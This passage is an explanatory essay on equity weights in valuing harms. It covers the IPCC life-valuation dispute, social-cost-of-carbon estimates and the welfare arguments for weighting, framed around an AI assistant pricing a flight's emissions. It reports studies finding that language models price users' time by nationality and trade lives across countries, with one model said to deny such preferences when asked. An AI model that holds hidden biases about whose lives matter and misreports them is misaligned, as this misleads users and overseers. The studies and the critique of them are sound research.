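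The critics thought the numbers would affect policy. The chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world's yearly output. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, argued that cutting emissions would cost more than 2%, so governments would conclude that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied that the chapter was a case for inaction.

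The two sides also disagreed about whether equal values would change the result. David Pearce told New Scientist that averaging the values would make little difference to the conclusions. Times Higher Education reported that the redrafted summary said equal values would have reversed the conclusions. Both claims can be right, because they refer to different common values. Suppose poor countries have four times as many people as rich countries, and climate change kills four people in poor countries and one in a rich country.

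| Value of a life | Total damage | Share in poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $1.9 million | 21% |
| $380,000 everywhere (the average) | $1.9 million | 80% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $7.5 million | 80% |

Averaging leaves the total unchanged but shifts most of it to the poor countries, while using the rich-country value roughly quadruples the total. The final published version of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* likewise states that the global average could leave total damage unchanged and that the rich-country value would raise it several times. It also notes that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. However, averaging leaves the total unchanged only if deaths are spread in proportion to population. If all five deaths happened in poor countries, averaging would raise the total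 from $500,000 to $1.9 million.

The total matters more than the shares for an assistant, since the penalty for a flight is a single number. A designer who adopts the global average to treat people equally may find that this penalty hardly changes.

Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, argued for valuing a life at $1.5 million everywhere. They objected to the economists' use of willingness to pay, which is limited by what people have. They argued that someone who suffers a loss at another's hands should instead be asked what compensation they would accept, which has no such limit. They also wanted equal prices for other losses. The chapter's sources valued a hectare of Chinese wetland at a tenth of the value of a hectare in the rich countries, partly because of its recreational use, but Meyer and Cooper saw no reason to think that future Chinese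 people would need wetlands less.

Their point about compensation is a good one for diffuse harm in general. Asking what residents would pay for quiet assumes that drivers have a right to make noise and residents must buy them off. Since the residents never agreed to the noise, it seems at least as reasonable to assume they have a right to quiet and ask how much money they would accept to give it up. But those sums are harder to estimate, and for a serious risk of death they may have no upper limit.

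Meyer and Cooper's own estimate of the damage in 2050 was 12 to 130% of world output. It is little help in judging the effect of equal values alone, because they also added deaths from malaria and malnutrition, allowed for a wider range of temperatures and changed several other assumptions. Meyer also criticized the chapter for assuming that people in poor countries would stay poor, while other parts of the IPCC's work assumed that their incomes would grow. This criticism applies even if harms are valued by willingness to pay, because people with higher incomes would pay more to avoid risks.

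David Pearce replied to the demand for valuing lives equally by saying that "we would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving," as quoted in Times Higher Education. This is a serious objection to using the rich-country value for everything a poor country spends on its own citizens. It is a weaker objection to using a common value for harm that people in one country do to people in another, and hardly an objection to using the global average, which is below the rich-country figure.

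In *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation*, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1998) found that damage estimates are quite sensitive to equity weights, to the values assigned to each unit of harm, and to the choice between willingness to pay and compensation. The IPCC moved towards a common value for life. Its 2001 report values an average life worldwide at about 1 million euros, and the IPCC (2007) described that report as recommending uniform averages to treat all human beings as equal. Studies that follow this advice have already weighted deaths at η = 1, so anyone who applies equity weights to their totals has to take the deaths out first.

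### How language models price an hour

The economists of 1995 at least published their values, so other people could object to them. But an assistant built on a language model may put a price on people's time that nobody chose.

He and colleagues tested this with five models: Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They told each model that it managed a user's appointments and made all decisions alone. The user had just arrived at an appointment, had already paid, and had nothing else to do that day. The user could get some money back by waiting 60 minutes, and the model had to answer yes or no. The researchers varied only the user's country, covering all 193 members of the United Nations, and the offer, which rose from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps. They ran each question five times and estimated the amount at which the model switched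 from refusing to accepting. They repeated everything with two rewordings of the prompt.

The switch came at an average of $12.2 for users in Europe and $7.5 for users in Africa, across the five models and three wordings. The averages for the other continents were between $8.7 and $9.3.

| Model | Europe | Africa | Variation between countries that mean income accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.3 | $1.1 | 84% |
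| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.6 | $2.3 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $8.8 | $4.6 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.7 | $13.1 | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $18.5 | $16.5 | 24% |

On these figures, an assistant built on GLM-5.2 would make a typical African user wait an hour for about a dollar, but would require six dollars to make a European user wait as long. The last column covers the 113 countries with income data. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro price time roughly by earnings, as transport economists do, and He and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from related texts in their training data. Income explains much less of the other three models' behavior.

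Those three models were also the most sensitive to wording, which is all that differs between the prompts. Mistral Large 3 gave continental averages between $9 and $18 under two of the prompts and exactly $25 for all 193 countries under the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave $25 for most countries under the third prompt. GPT-5.4 mini hardly distinguished between countries under the first prompt but did under the other two. The table's figures for these models therefore combine quite different behaviours.

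The limits on the offers distort the averages too. He et al. recorded any switching point below $1 as $1 and any above $25 as $25. GLM-5.2's African average is close to the $1 minimum, so its real gap between the continents may be wider than the table shows. The $25 maximum also hides any differences that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 would have made above it.

The switching point is a price for an hour, not an equity weight, which would multiply that price. The user who waits also gets the money, so the user's choice delays no one else. Nobody asked the models to favour the poor or told them what the user earned, and He and colleagues take no position on which pattern would be fair.

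The results matter for anyone who has a model estimate a harm and then applies an income weight. At η = 1, a stranger with a tenth of the reference income gets a weight of 10. If the model's price for an hour already falls with income, as GLM-5.2's does, the weight offsets the fall. If the model gives $25 for everyone, as Mistral Large 3 did under one prompt, the stranger's hour counts as $250, compared with $25 for someone at the reference income. This would repeat the mistake in the last row of the street table, and a small change in the prompt could be enough to cause it.

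### Exchange rates between lives

With lives, at least one model seemed to lean the other way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as some number of people in one country being saved from a terminal illness and some other number being saved in another country. The model had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers put each pair in both orders. From many such answers they estimated a score for every outcome, allowing for inconsistency. They then fitted a curve for each country,

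score = a × ln(number of people saved) + b

and read off how many lives in one country had the same score as one life in another.

Roughly ten American lives scored the same as one Japanese life for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues regard these rates as a morally concerning bias and note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

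A critic then reran the experiment with the published code, using both the original wording and a new one. The original wording mentioned only the people each option would save. The new wording also said that the people in the other option would die. In the rerun, one Japanese life counted as much as about 6.2 American lives with the original wording and about 1.7 with the new wording. One Nigerian life counted as much as 1.87 Japanese lives with the original wording and 1.21 with the new wording. The order of the three countries stayed the same, but most of the difference between them disappeared.

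The critic argued that the model had been rating pieces of news. News that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is simply good, because malaria is common in Nigeria, while news that an American has recovered is mixed, because it also means that an American caught malaria. A model could rank the news about the Nigerian higher while still valuing the two lives equally.

The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world, so a wording that implies different states should produce different scores. The first author also rejected the malaria analogy, because people die of terminal illness everywhere, and reported that other phrasings had given very similar results, but that the rates came much closer to one when the models could reason before answering. That last point fits the critic's view better than the paper's. If a few more words in the prompt or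 some time to think removes most of a tenfold difference, the figure of ten is a poor guide to what an assistant would do when real people could die. The remaining gap of 1.7 may be a real preference, noise or an effect of the new wording.

Even taken at face value, the rates would not be equity weights. The model chose between numbers of lives, with no money values to weight and no incomes to base the weights on. The ranking puts Japan well above the United States, although both are rich. No developer is known to have set these rates on purpose. If someone had applied weights at η = 1 to values of life proportional to income, every exchange rate would have been one.

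## What equity weights do to the social cost of carbon

Economists have probably studied equity weights more closely for carbon dioxide than for any other diffuse harm. They began in the mid-1990s, and their weighted estimates run from about a dollar a tonne to more than $1,300. Much of that range comes from discounting, the choice of reference income and changes in the models, so a designer has to separate these effects from the effect of the weights before using any figure in a penalty.

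### From an extra tonne to a price

To calculate the social cost of carbon, economists run a model of the world economy and climate twice, the second time with an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The difference in damage between the two runs is the harm the extra tonne does.

*Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), the German Environment Agency's guide to pricing pollution, describes how a 2022 model called GIVE (Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator) works. GIVE starts from projections of population and economic growth, which imply future emissions. A climate module converts these emissions into greenhouse gas concentrations, temperatures and sea levels. Other modules estimate the resulting damage and its money value. They do this for each country for heat deaths, energy use in buildings and sea-level rise, and for each of 16 world regions for farming. The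 model then discounts each year's damage to the present and adds up the results. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

Without equity weights, heat deaths make up 49% of GIVE's central estimate, farming 45%, energy 5% and sea-level rise 1%. The model leaves out many harms, including extreme weather, biodiversity loss, migration, conflict and tipping points. Eser and colleagues expect that covering more of the damage, or erring on the side of caution, would raise the estimate at least tenfold, which is as large as most estimates of the effect of equity weights.

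The weights enter when the model adds up the damage. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, write the social cost of carbon as a sum over all people, years and possible futures. For a single future, it is the sum of

(reference income / income)^η × damage / (1 + δ)^t

where "damage" is what the extra tonne costs one person in year t, "income" is that person's income in the same year, and δ is the pure rate of time preference. The reference income is an income today.

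The first factor is the usual equity weight, but with incomes that change over time, so it also gives less weight to losses for people whom economic growth has made richer. Most published estimates keep only this effect of growth. They use the world's average income in each year instead of individual incomes, so a dollar lost in 2080 counts for less than a dollar lost today, but it counts the same in Chad as in Switzerland. Zito Guerriero and colleagues point out that this applies diminishing marginal utility inconsistently. In a database of 515 studies with original estimates, they found equity weights in almost 40% of the studies from 2000 to 2005, but in fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025.

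### The first weighted estimates

Azar and Sterner's *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* (1996) assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost rich and poor regions alike 1.5% of their income. With η at 1 and δ at zero, this gave $260 to $590 per tonne of carbon for time horizons of 300 to 1,000 years, or $71 to $161 per tonne of carbon dioxide (a tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide). At η = 1, losing 1.5% of income reduces everyone's utility by the same amount, so people in poor and rich regions counted equally.

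Azar and Sterner's result was 50 to 100 times as high as an estimate the economist William Nordhaus made with a model called DICE. But they also used a lower discount rate and a more accurate model of the carbon cycle, so the equity weights explain only part of the gap.

In *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997) responded to the dispute over how a chapter of the IPCC's report valued lives. They kept the chapter's method of valuing harm by willingness to pay, but showed how someone who considers the distribution of income unfair can correct for it when adding up the values. They found that weights can raise the worldwide total considerably. Some versions reduce it, because people above the reference income get weights below 1 and rich countries may bear much of the damage in money terms.

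### The same damage in different people's dollars

In *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (2007), Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol used FUND, a model that divides the world into 16 regions. They set η at 1 and calculated the weighted damage once for each region, using that region's average income as the reference. The table gives some of their results for a scenario with fast economic growth and δ at zero. Their figures are per tonne of carbon, and the last column converts them to figures per tonne of carbon dioxide.

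| Reference income | Per tonne of carbon | Per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea | $354 | $97 |
| United States | $269 | $73 |
| Western Europe | $234 | $64 |
| World average | $50 | $14 |
| China | $20 | $5 |
| South Asia | $4.4 | $1.2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3.4 | $0.9 |
| No weights | $26 | $7 |

The highest weighted figure is about 100 times the lowest, although they differ only in their unit. The range matters to an assistant because its users have different incomes. On these numbers, equity weights raise the penalty per tonne of carbon dioxide from $7 to $73 for an average American user, but lower it from $7 to about $1 for an average South Asian user. A dollar also counts for more when it belongs to the South Asian user, so the assistant should ask that user to give up fewer dollars.

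At η = 1, the ratio between two weighted rows equals the ratio of the two regions' incomes, so American incomes in FUND were about 79 times those in sub-Saharan Africa. FUND used market exchange rates, which exaggerate the gap because many goods and services cost less in poor countries. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) lists 2014 incomes adjusted for purchasing power, and there the American figure is only 18 times the sub-Saharan one.

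If exchange rates account for the whole difference, they don't affect the weighted total at η = 1, as long as damage and incomes are in the same units, because a loss is the same share of income either way. But at η = 1.4, a one-dollar loss in sub-Saharan Africa, measured at market rates, counts as about $450 using market incomes and about $250 using incomes adjusted for purchasing power.

Anthoff and colleagues also found an error in earlier estimates from FUND. Tol's 1999 method weighted each year's damage relative to the world's average income in that year, then discounted it using the growth rate of the region where it occurred. The weighting already converts damage into the dollars of a person with average income, so the discount rate should follow world average growth. Regional rates discount damage too heavily in poor regions where incomes grow faster than the world average. In the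 scenario above, the error reduces the weighted estimate from $50.3 to $26.2 per tonne of carbon, almost exactly the unweighted figure.

Weights can even turn a benefit into a cost. With δ at 3%, FUND's unweighted estimates showed a small net benefit from an extra tonne in all five of the scenarios that Anthoff and colleagues tried. In a scenario with slow growth, weighting turned a benefit of $2.4 into a cost of $2.5, because modest damage in sub-Saharan Africa received a very high weight. In the fast-growth scenario, it increased the benefit from $3.8 to $31.6. Weights magnify whatever happens to poor people, including any gains that the model predicts for them. (GIVE's central estimate is a cost of $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so the sign is less of an issue in newer work.)

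### Why a higher η can lower the estimate

A higher η can lower the social cost of carbon, even though it means more concern for the poor. In Anthoff and colleagues' fast-growth scenario, with American income as the reference and δ at zero, the estimate fell from $741 per tonne of carbon at η = 0.5 to $269 at η = 1 and $188 at η = 1.2. With slow growth, it fell slightly, from $1,681 to $1,610, then rose to $1,732.

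Suppose an extra tonne does a dollar of damage in the United States and a dollar in a poorer country with the same population, both a century from now. By then, American incomes have quadrupled, and incomes in the poorer country have risen eightfold, from a sixteenth of today's American income to half of it. The equity weights use today's American income as the reference, and δ is zero.

| η | American loss, weighted | Poorer country's loss, weighted | Weighted total | Unweighted total, discounted for world growth | Weighted ÷ unweighted |
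|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $1.41 | $1.91 | $0.97 | 2.0 |
| 1 | $0.25 | $2.00 | $2.25 | $0.47 | 4.8 |
| 1.4 | $0.14 | $2.64 | $2.78 | $0.27 | 10.5 |
| 2 | $0.06 | $4.00 | $4.06 | $0.11 | 36 |

As η rises, the American loss shrinks because future Americans are richer than Americans are now, while the poorer country's loss grows because its people are still poorer than that. At low η the American loss falls faster than the other loss rises, so the total dips before it climbs. If the poorer country's income had passed today's American income by then, both losses would shrink and the total would keep falling. This is broadly why the fast-growth scenario gives lower estimates at higher η.

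Prest and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve in the GIVE model. Because η also affects discounting and the treatment of risk, the curve doesn't isolate the effect of the equity weights.

### The effect of weighting alone

Prest and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by calculating the social cost of carbon twice for each pair of values of η and δ, discounting the future the same way both times. One calculation gave each country a weight based on its income relative to the United States, and the other gave every country a weight of 1. The ratio of the two results corresponds to the last column of the example.

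At η = 1.4, the value in the 2023 American guidelines, weighting multiplied the estimated social cost of carbon by nearly 8. The factor was roughly 4 to 10 for η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25 at η = 2. Changing δ made almost no difference to these ratios. The ratios are high because the median American income is above the 90th percentile of world incomes, so more than nine people in ten get a weight above 1. When a regulation affects only Americans, about half have weights above 1 and half below, so the effects partly offset.

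Prest and colleagues also report an increase from GIVE's default of $185 a tonne, without weights, to more than $1,300 with them. The two figures use different discounting, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the weights. The higher figure uses a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1.4, with η applied to both discounting and weighting. Dividing it by the isolated ratio gives an unweighted figure of roughly $170 under the same discounting, which is close to $185 by coincidence. With δ at 1.5%, the weighted estimate is only about $400, although the ratio is still nearly 8. Multiplying $185 by 8 gives $1,480, which matches neither weighted estimate.

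Anthoff and Emmerling found a smaller effect because they used separate parameters for inequality between regions and inequality over time. A new parameter, γ (gamma), expresses aversion to inequality between regions. They used it to calculate an equivalent income for each year, which is the income that would give the same welfare as the world's actual unequal incomes if everyone had it. For two equally populous regions with incomes of $10,000 and $40,000, the average is $25,000, but at γ = 1 the equivalent income is $20,000. They applied η only to the growth of the equivalent income over time.

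With η at 1.5, δ at 1.5% and γ at 0.7, weighting multiplied the estimated social cost of carbon by about 2.5, from $15.7 to $41.2 a tonne in the RICE model and from $3.0 to $7.6 in FUND. When American income was the reference, raising γ while keeping η fixed always increased the estimate. The U-shape disappears because the discount rate no longer changes with concern for the poor.

This is consistent with the factor of nearly 8, because the two estimates use different values of η. Prest and colleagues' ratio is 1 when η is 0 and about 4 when η is 1, so one would expect about 2.5 at 0.7. Anthoff and Emmerling chose 0.7 partly because of an estimate based on foreign aid, which also reflects how much rich countries are willing to give. Someone who wants the weights to represent diminishing marginal utility has good reason to use a higher value, which would bring the factor closer to 8 for an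 American user.

The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because David Anthoff worked on most of them. He co-wrote the papers with Hepburn and Tol, with Emmerling, and with Prest, and he adapted GIVE for the German handbook. Prest and colleagues note that Germany's earlier weighting produced a similar factor, but that weighting relied on FUND, which Anthoff also helped develop.

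The earlier flight example shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The cheaper flight saves the user $40 but emits 0.3 tonnes more, so the more expensive flight wins if carbon costs more than $133 a tonne. The weighted figures below suit a user with a typical American income. (The dollars are from different years.)

| Estimate | Per tonne | Penalty for 0.3 tonnes | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
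| RICE, unweighted | $15.7 | $5 | Cheaper |
| RICE, γ = 0.7 | $41.2 | $12 | Cheaper |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2023, unweighted | $190 | $57 | More expensive |
| GIVE, η = 1.4, δ = 1.5% | $400 | $120 | More expensive |
| GIVE, η = 1.4, δ = 0.1% | More than $1,300 | More than $390 | More expensive |

This choice depends less on the weights than on the model and the discount rate. Using the EPA's figure, the cheaper flight is the worse choice even without weights, but it is still the better choice using the weighted RICE figure. The weights would change the answer for a user who saves $100, which is more than the EPA's penalty but less than either weighted penalty from GIVE.

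### Who within a region bears the damage

All these estimates use averages for countries or regions, so they miss poor people in richer places. Anthoff and colleagues tested the effect of this averaging by adding national incomes to FUND's 16 regions. In the fast-growth scenario, with δ at zero and American income as the reference, the estimate rose from $269 per tonne of carbon to $307 if inequality between the countries in each region gradually disappears by 2300, $352 if it stays the same, and $500 if it widens. The published version of the paper reports that using national data can more than double an estimate.

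Anthoff and Emmerling found that using national data slightly lowered their estimates, from $41.2 to $39.5 a tonne in RICE and from $7.6 to $7.0 in FUND. Their results differ from those of Anthoff and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions about who is harmed within a region. Anthoff and colleagues spread a region's damage evenly over its people, so poor countries lose a larger share of their income. Anthoff and Emmerling made damage proportional to income, so richer countries, which have lower weights, bear more of it in dollars. If damage is proportional to income and both γ and η are 1, national data make no difference, since everyone's weighted loss is the same.

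Prest and colleagues expect weighting by income within countries to raise their estimate. That seems likely if poor households lose a larger share of their income to climate change than rich ones do, but GIVE works at the country level, so it can't be used to test this.

The social cost of carbon also depends on how lives are valued, because heat deaths make up almost half of GIVE's unweighted estimate. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report calculations by Bressler (2025) in which one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 deaths in Niger when each country's willingness to pay sets the value of life. Using the world's average value everywhere raised the social cost of carbon from $237 to $380, which suggests that the deaths fall disproportionately on poorer countries. Keeping the national values and applying equity weights can raise the estimate by a factor of 50. A designer who takes a weighted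 figure from the literature therefore needs to know how deaths were valued, as well as the η and reference income used.

### What governments use

Germany has the clearest official practice. Its Environment Agency has recommended equity weights since the first edition of the handbook in 2007. In the December 2025 edition, Eser and colleagues put the damage from a tonne emitted in 2025 at €990 with δ at zero and €345 with δ at 1%. Analysts who use one value should also test the other. Both figures are weighted to German income, so they differ only because of time preference. At 1%, well-being 60 years from now counts for 55% as much as well-being today.

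The handbook explains the weights with a ratio of incomes, which corresponds to η = 1. Eser and colleagues describe the result as the damage that would occur if the whole world had Germany's income level. They ignore income differences within Germany.

For flights, they also suggest multiplying the emissions by three when nothing more specific is known, because burning fuel at high altitude does extra damage. The 0.3 tonnes in the flight example would then cost €891 at the higher value and about €310 at the lower one. An assistant that used German figures would recommend the more expensive flight to a user with a typical German income, even if the cheaper one saved several times $40.

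The US government allowed equity weights for little more than a year. The Office of Management and Budget permitted them in the new Circular A-4, issued on 9 November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the circular applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to the remaining final regulations from January 2025. A White House list of memoranda dates its withdrawal to 12 February 2025, when the office brought back the 2003 version. The EPA's estimate of $190 never included equity weights. It was more than triple the previous official figure, mainly because the EPA lowered the discount rate from 3% to 2%.

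The government then largely gave up pricing carbon. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in May to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require, and to count only domestic effects unless the law demands more. Clark expected the cases in which agencies must put a money value on emissions to be "few to none", and argued that too much is uncertain, including future economic growth, the discount rate and whether emissions are changing the climate at all. The first two are real difficulties, as the range of estimates shows, but climate scientists have settled the third. Leaving out the price doesn't remove the uncertainty, since the agency then treats the damage as zero.

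Some interest has since moved to the states. In August, Prest (2026) published *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a guide for analysts who want to use the figure in state policy.

Britain used an equity-weighted social cost of carbon in the early 2000s, as Anthoff and Emmerling note. In 2009 it switched to carbon values based on the cost of meeting its emissions targets. These values measure the cost of cutting emissions rather than the damage emissions do, so equity weights for the victims of climate change don't apply to them. Eser and colleagues reject this method for estimating damage, because a government that sets a weaker target gets a lower price for the same harm. Under the distributional weighting in the 2026 Green Book, British officials can give extra weight to a cost that falls on a poor household in Leeds, but the incomes of the people harmed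 by emissions don't affect the carbon price they use.

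## The welfare case for weighting

For an American user, equity weights can multiply the penalty on a tonne of carbon dioxide several times over. The usual justification is an argument about well-being:

1. What matters about a harm is the well-being that people lose.
2. Losing a dollar costs a poor person more well-being than it costs a rich person.
3. A loss of well-being matters equally, whoever suffers it.
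4. So a dollar of harm to a poor person should count for more than a dollar of harm to a rich person.

The conclusion gives a poor person's dollar more weight only because losing it reduces welfare more. It follows from the premises, but critics have attacked all three.

### Rights and desert

Suppose a driver scrapes two parked cars and each repair costs $500. A court would order the driver to pay each owner $500 without asking which of them is richer. Someone who thinks about harm in terms of rights could agree with the court, because both owners were entitled to an undamaged car. In *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights*, Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) accept that a libertarian view of this kind, based only on rights and procedures, doesn't fit into any system of welfare weights.

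However, the court can ignore the owners' incomes because the driver pays. Once both cars are repaired, neither owner has lost much, so there is little harm left to weight. If the driver paid nothing, the poorer owner might have to go without a car. Nobody compensates the people harmed by a flight's carbon dioxide. A strict right against every uncompensated harm would rule out most flights and car journeys, so people who believe in rights usually tolerate small harms. An assistant still needs a way to compare the harms that rights permit.

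A related objection is that people deserve what they earn, so an assistant should protect every dollar equally. This is a coherent reason not to weight losses of money, but it doesn't justify valuing a rich person's sleep above a poor person's, as an assistant does when it adds up willingness to pay without weights. Someone who holds this view should want sleep valued equally, which already amounts to weighting willingness to pay at η = 1.

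### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Two people with the same income and tastes may be willing to pay the same amount for a fishing trip, yet one may enjoy it more. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, use this example to show that we can't tell from willingness to pay who gains more well-being. Surveys have the same problem, since one person may give a six out of ten to the same level of well-being that another gives an eight. Economists adopted the Kaldor–Hicks test partly to avoid comparing well-being between people.

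Acland and Greenberg reply that weights are used to compare groups, so individual differences cancel out if people who are hard to please are equally common among rich and poor. They admit that nobody can test this assumption, because economists lack the measure of well-being that a test would need. Still, the reply suits diffuse harm, which falls on thousands or billions of people at once.

Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that behaviour doesn't show how much a dollar is worth at different incomes, even to the same person. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain $50,000 a year and a coin toss between $25,000 and $100,000. Economists would normally infer that η is 1, so that going from $25,000 to $50,000 adds as much well-being as going from $50,000 to $100,000. But someone who gets the same well-being from every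 dollar and dislikes uncertainty could be indifferent too. Estimates based on saving have a similar flaw, because people may just prefer a steady standard of living.

Acland and Greenberg treat η as a technical question for economists. They pooled 1,727 estimates from 158 studies and got a mean of 1.61 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.04), but pooling can't remove an error that many of the estimates share. Hammitt concludes that people have to choose weights by judgement, and that evidence can inform their choice but can't confirm it.

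Hammitt's argument is convincing about the size of the weights but casts little doubt on their direction. As Acland and Greenberg point out, an extra $100 a month might give someone on $10,000 a year a third meal each day, while someone on $100,000 might spend it on one nice evening out. It is hard to believe that these gains are equal, or that nobody can say which is larger. An analyst who is unsure whether η is 1 or 2 also has no reason to choose zero.

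### Income as a proxy

Even if a dollar is usually worth more to people with less money, income is a crude measure of its value to a particular person. Hammitt notes that poor health can reduce the value of extra money, because a sick person has fewer ways to enjoy it, but that large medical bills can raise it. Taxes, benefits and the number of people in a household also matter.

Intuitions about who is poor can also be wrong. In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, a report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Acland (2025) calculated average weights for the people affected by several proposed American regulations. One rule would have raised the pay of teachers in Head Start, a preschool programme. Acland expected these teachers to have a weight well above 1, but their average weight was 0.71 because many of them live with people who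 earn much more. Workers exposed to dangerous heat had a weight of 1.02, almost the same as someone on the median income. Households with children in Head Start had a weight above 4.

Like Freeman and Groom, Acland averages people's weights, counting each in proportion to that person's share of the effect. Any measure proportional to that share will do, so the analyst can multiply the total harm by the average weight without working out a dollar figure for each household. For a rule on testing talc cosmetics for asbestos, Acland used the quantity each household bought to represent its share of the cost.

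The talc rule also shows that weights can matter when the same group gains and pays. The consumers who would benefit most were richer, on average, than those who would pay most, so the average weight was 1.397 for the benefits and 1.957 for the costs. In Acland's illustration, these weights turn a benefit of $10 million and a cost of $9 million into about $14 million and $17.6 million, so the rule fails because its weighted costs exceed its weighted benefits.

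In *The Use of Distributional Weights in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, Fleurbaey and Abi-Rafeh (2016) also argue that good weights are easier to design than people commonly believe. But they suggest considering simpler weights, such as ones based on objective indexes of well-being, because the ideal ones require so much information.

The errors in using income to estimate how much a dollar is worth to someone matter less when incomes are further apart. Suppose that illness or a large family doubles the value of a dollar. That could easily outweigh the effect of a 20% difference in average income between two streets, but it hardly matters when comparing a typical American with someone who has a fiftieth of the income. Income is therefore a much better guide for weighting the harms of carbon dioxide, which fall on people worldwide, than those of local traffic.

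### People who chose to earn less

Some people have low incomes because they prefer free time. Suppose a dentist earns $50,000 by working half the week at $50 an hour but could earn $100,000 full time, while a warehouse supervisor earns $50,000 by working full time at $25 an hour. Weighting by income would count a $100 loss equally for both, even though the dentist can replace the money with two hours' work and the supervisor needs four. The dentist is also no worse off than a full-time colleague who had the same options and chose to earn more.

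Hammitt accepts that weights should ideally depend on circumstances outside people's control, or allow for the part people are responsible for. Fleurbaey and Hammitt mention giving more weight to people from disadvantaged backgrounds as one way to do this. An assistant would then need to collect personal information about strangers beyond their incomes.

The objection is much weaker when the income differences are global, because a farmer in Niger who lives on $1,000 a year has not turned down a job that pays $50,000. But the objection is a good reason to keep the weights small within a rich city.

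### What the weights correct

Advocates of weighting often conflate three reasons for it. One is to adjust willingness to pay for differences in ability to pay, so that the monetary value assigned to a lost night's sleep reflects the harm to the person rather than their wealth.

That reason doesn't apply if a flood costs a rich person and a poor person $100 each in cash, because the $100 doesn't depend on what either can pay. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, would still give the poorer person's loss more weight, because losing $100 reduces their well-being more. This follows from diminishing marginal utility and requires no preference for equality.

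Now suppose both people lose the same amount of well-being. A utilitarian considers the two losses equally bad, but a prioritarian considers the poorer person's loss worse because that person was already worse off. This is the only case in which the weight expresses a moral concern for how well-being is distributed.

Acland and Greenberg want analysts to correct for diminishing marginal utility but to let democratically accountable decision makers decide whether to give the poor extra priority. They reserve the term "equity weight" for that extra priority. They compare two policies. The first raises the well-being of the rich by 100 units and lowers that of the poor by 25, and the second lowers the well-being of the rich by 100 units and raises that of the poor by 75. If gains and losses to the poor count double, both policies score 50, so an official who sees only the score can't tell that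 the first raises total well-being by 75 units and the second lowers it by 25.

This is good advice for a report to a minister, who can consider the total and the distribution separately. But an assistant about to book a flight has to act on a single score. If its designer leaves out extra priority for the worse off, the assistant acts as a utilitarian would.

### Adding a second curve

A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, u(c), where c is again a person's consumption. A prioritarian first passes each person's well-being through another function, g, and then adds up the results:

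utilitarian total = sum of u(c)

prioritarian total = sum of g(u(c))

The function g rises more and more slowly, just as u does, so a unit of well-being adds less to the total the better off a person already is. The effect of one more dollar is the product of the two slopes,

g′(u(c)) × u′(c)

so the weight has an extra factor that is above 1 for anyone poorer than the reference.

Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, use a version in which the slope of g is u^(−γ). Here γ is the strength of the priority, which is different from Anthoff and Emmerling's γ for inequality between regions. This version needs a zero point for well-being, and Adler and colleagues put it at a consumption of $500 a year, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. At η = 1, a person's well-being is then ln(c / 500), and the weight is

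w = (reference / income) × [ln(reference / 500) / ln(income / 500)]^γ

The table applies this formula with a reference income of $50,000.

| Income | Utilitarian weight | Extra factor at γ = 1 | Prioritarian weight at γ = 1 | Prioritarian weight at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $25,000 | 2 | 1.18 | 2.35 | 2.77 |
| $5,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
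| $1,000 | 50 | 6.6 | 332 | 2,207 |

Someone on $5,000 has 2.3 units of well-being and someone on $50,000 has 4.6. A dollar is worth ten times as many units to the poorer person, and at γ = 1 each of those units counts double, so the total weight is 20. For $30 of harm to people on $5,000, the penalty would be $300 on utilitarian grounds and $600 on prioritarian grounds.

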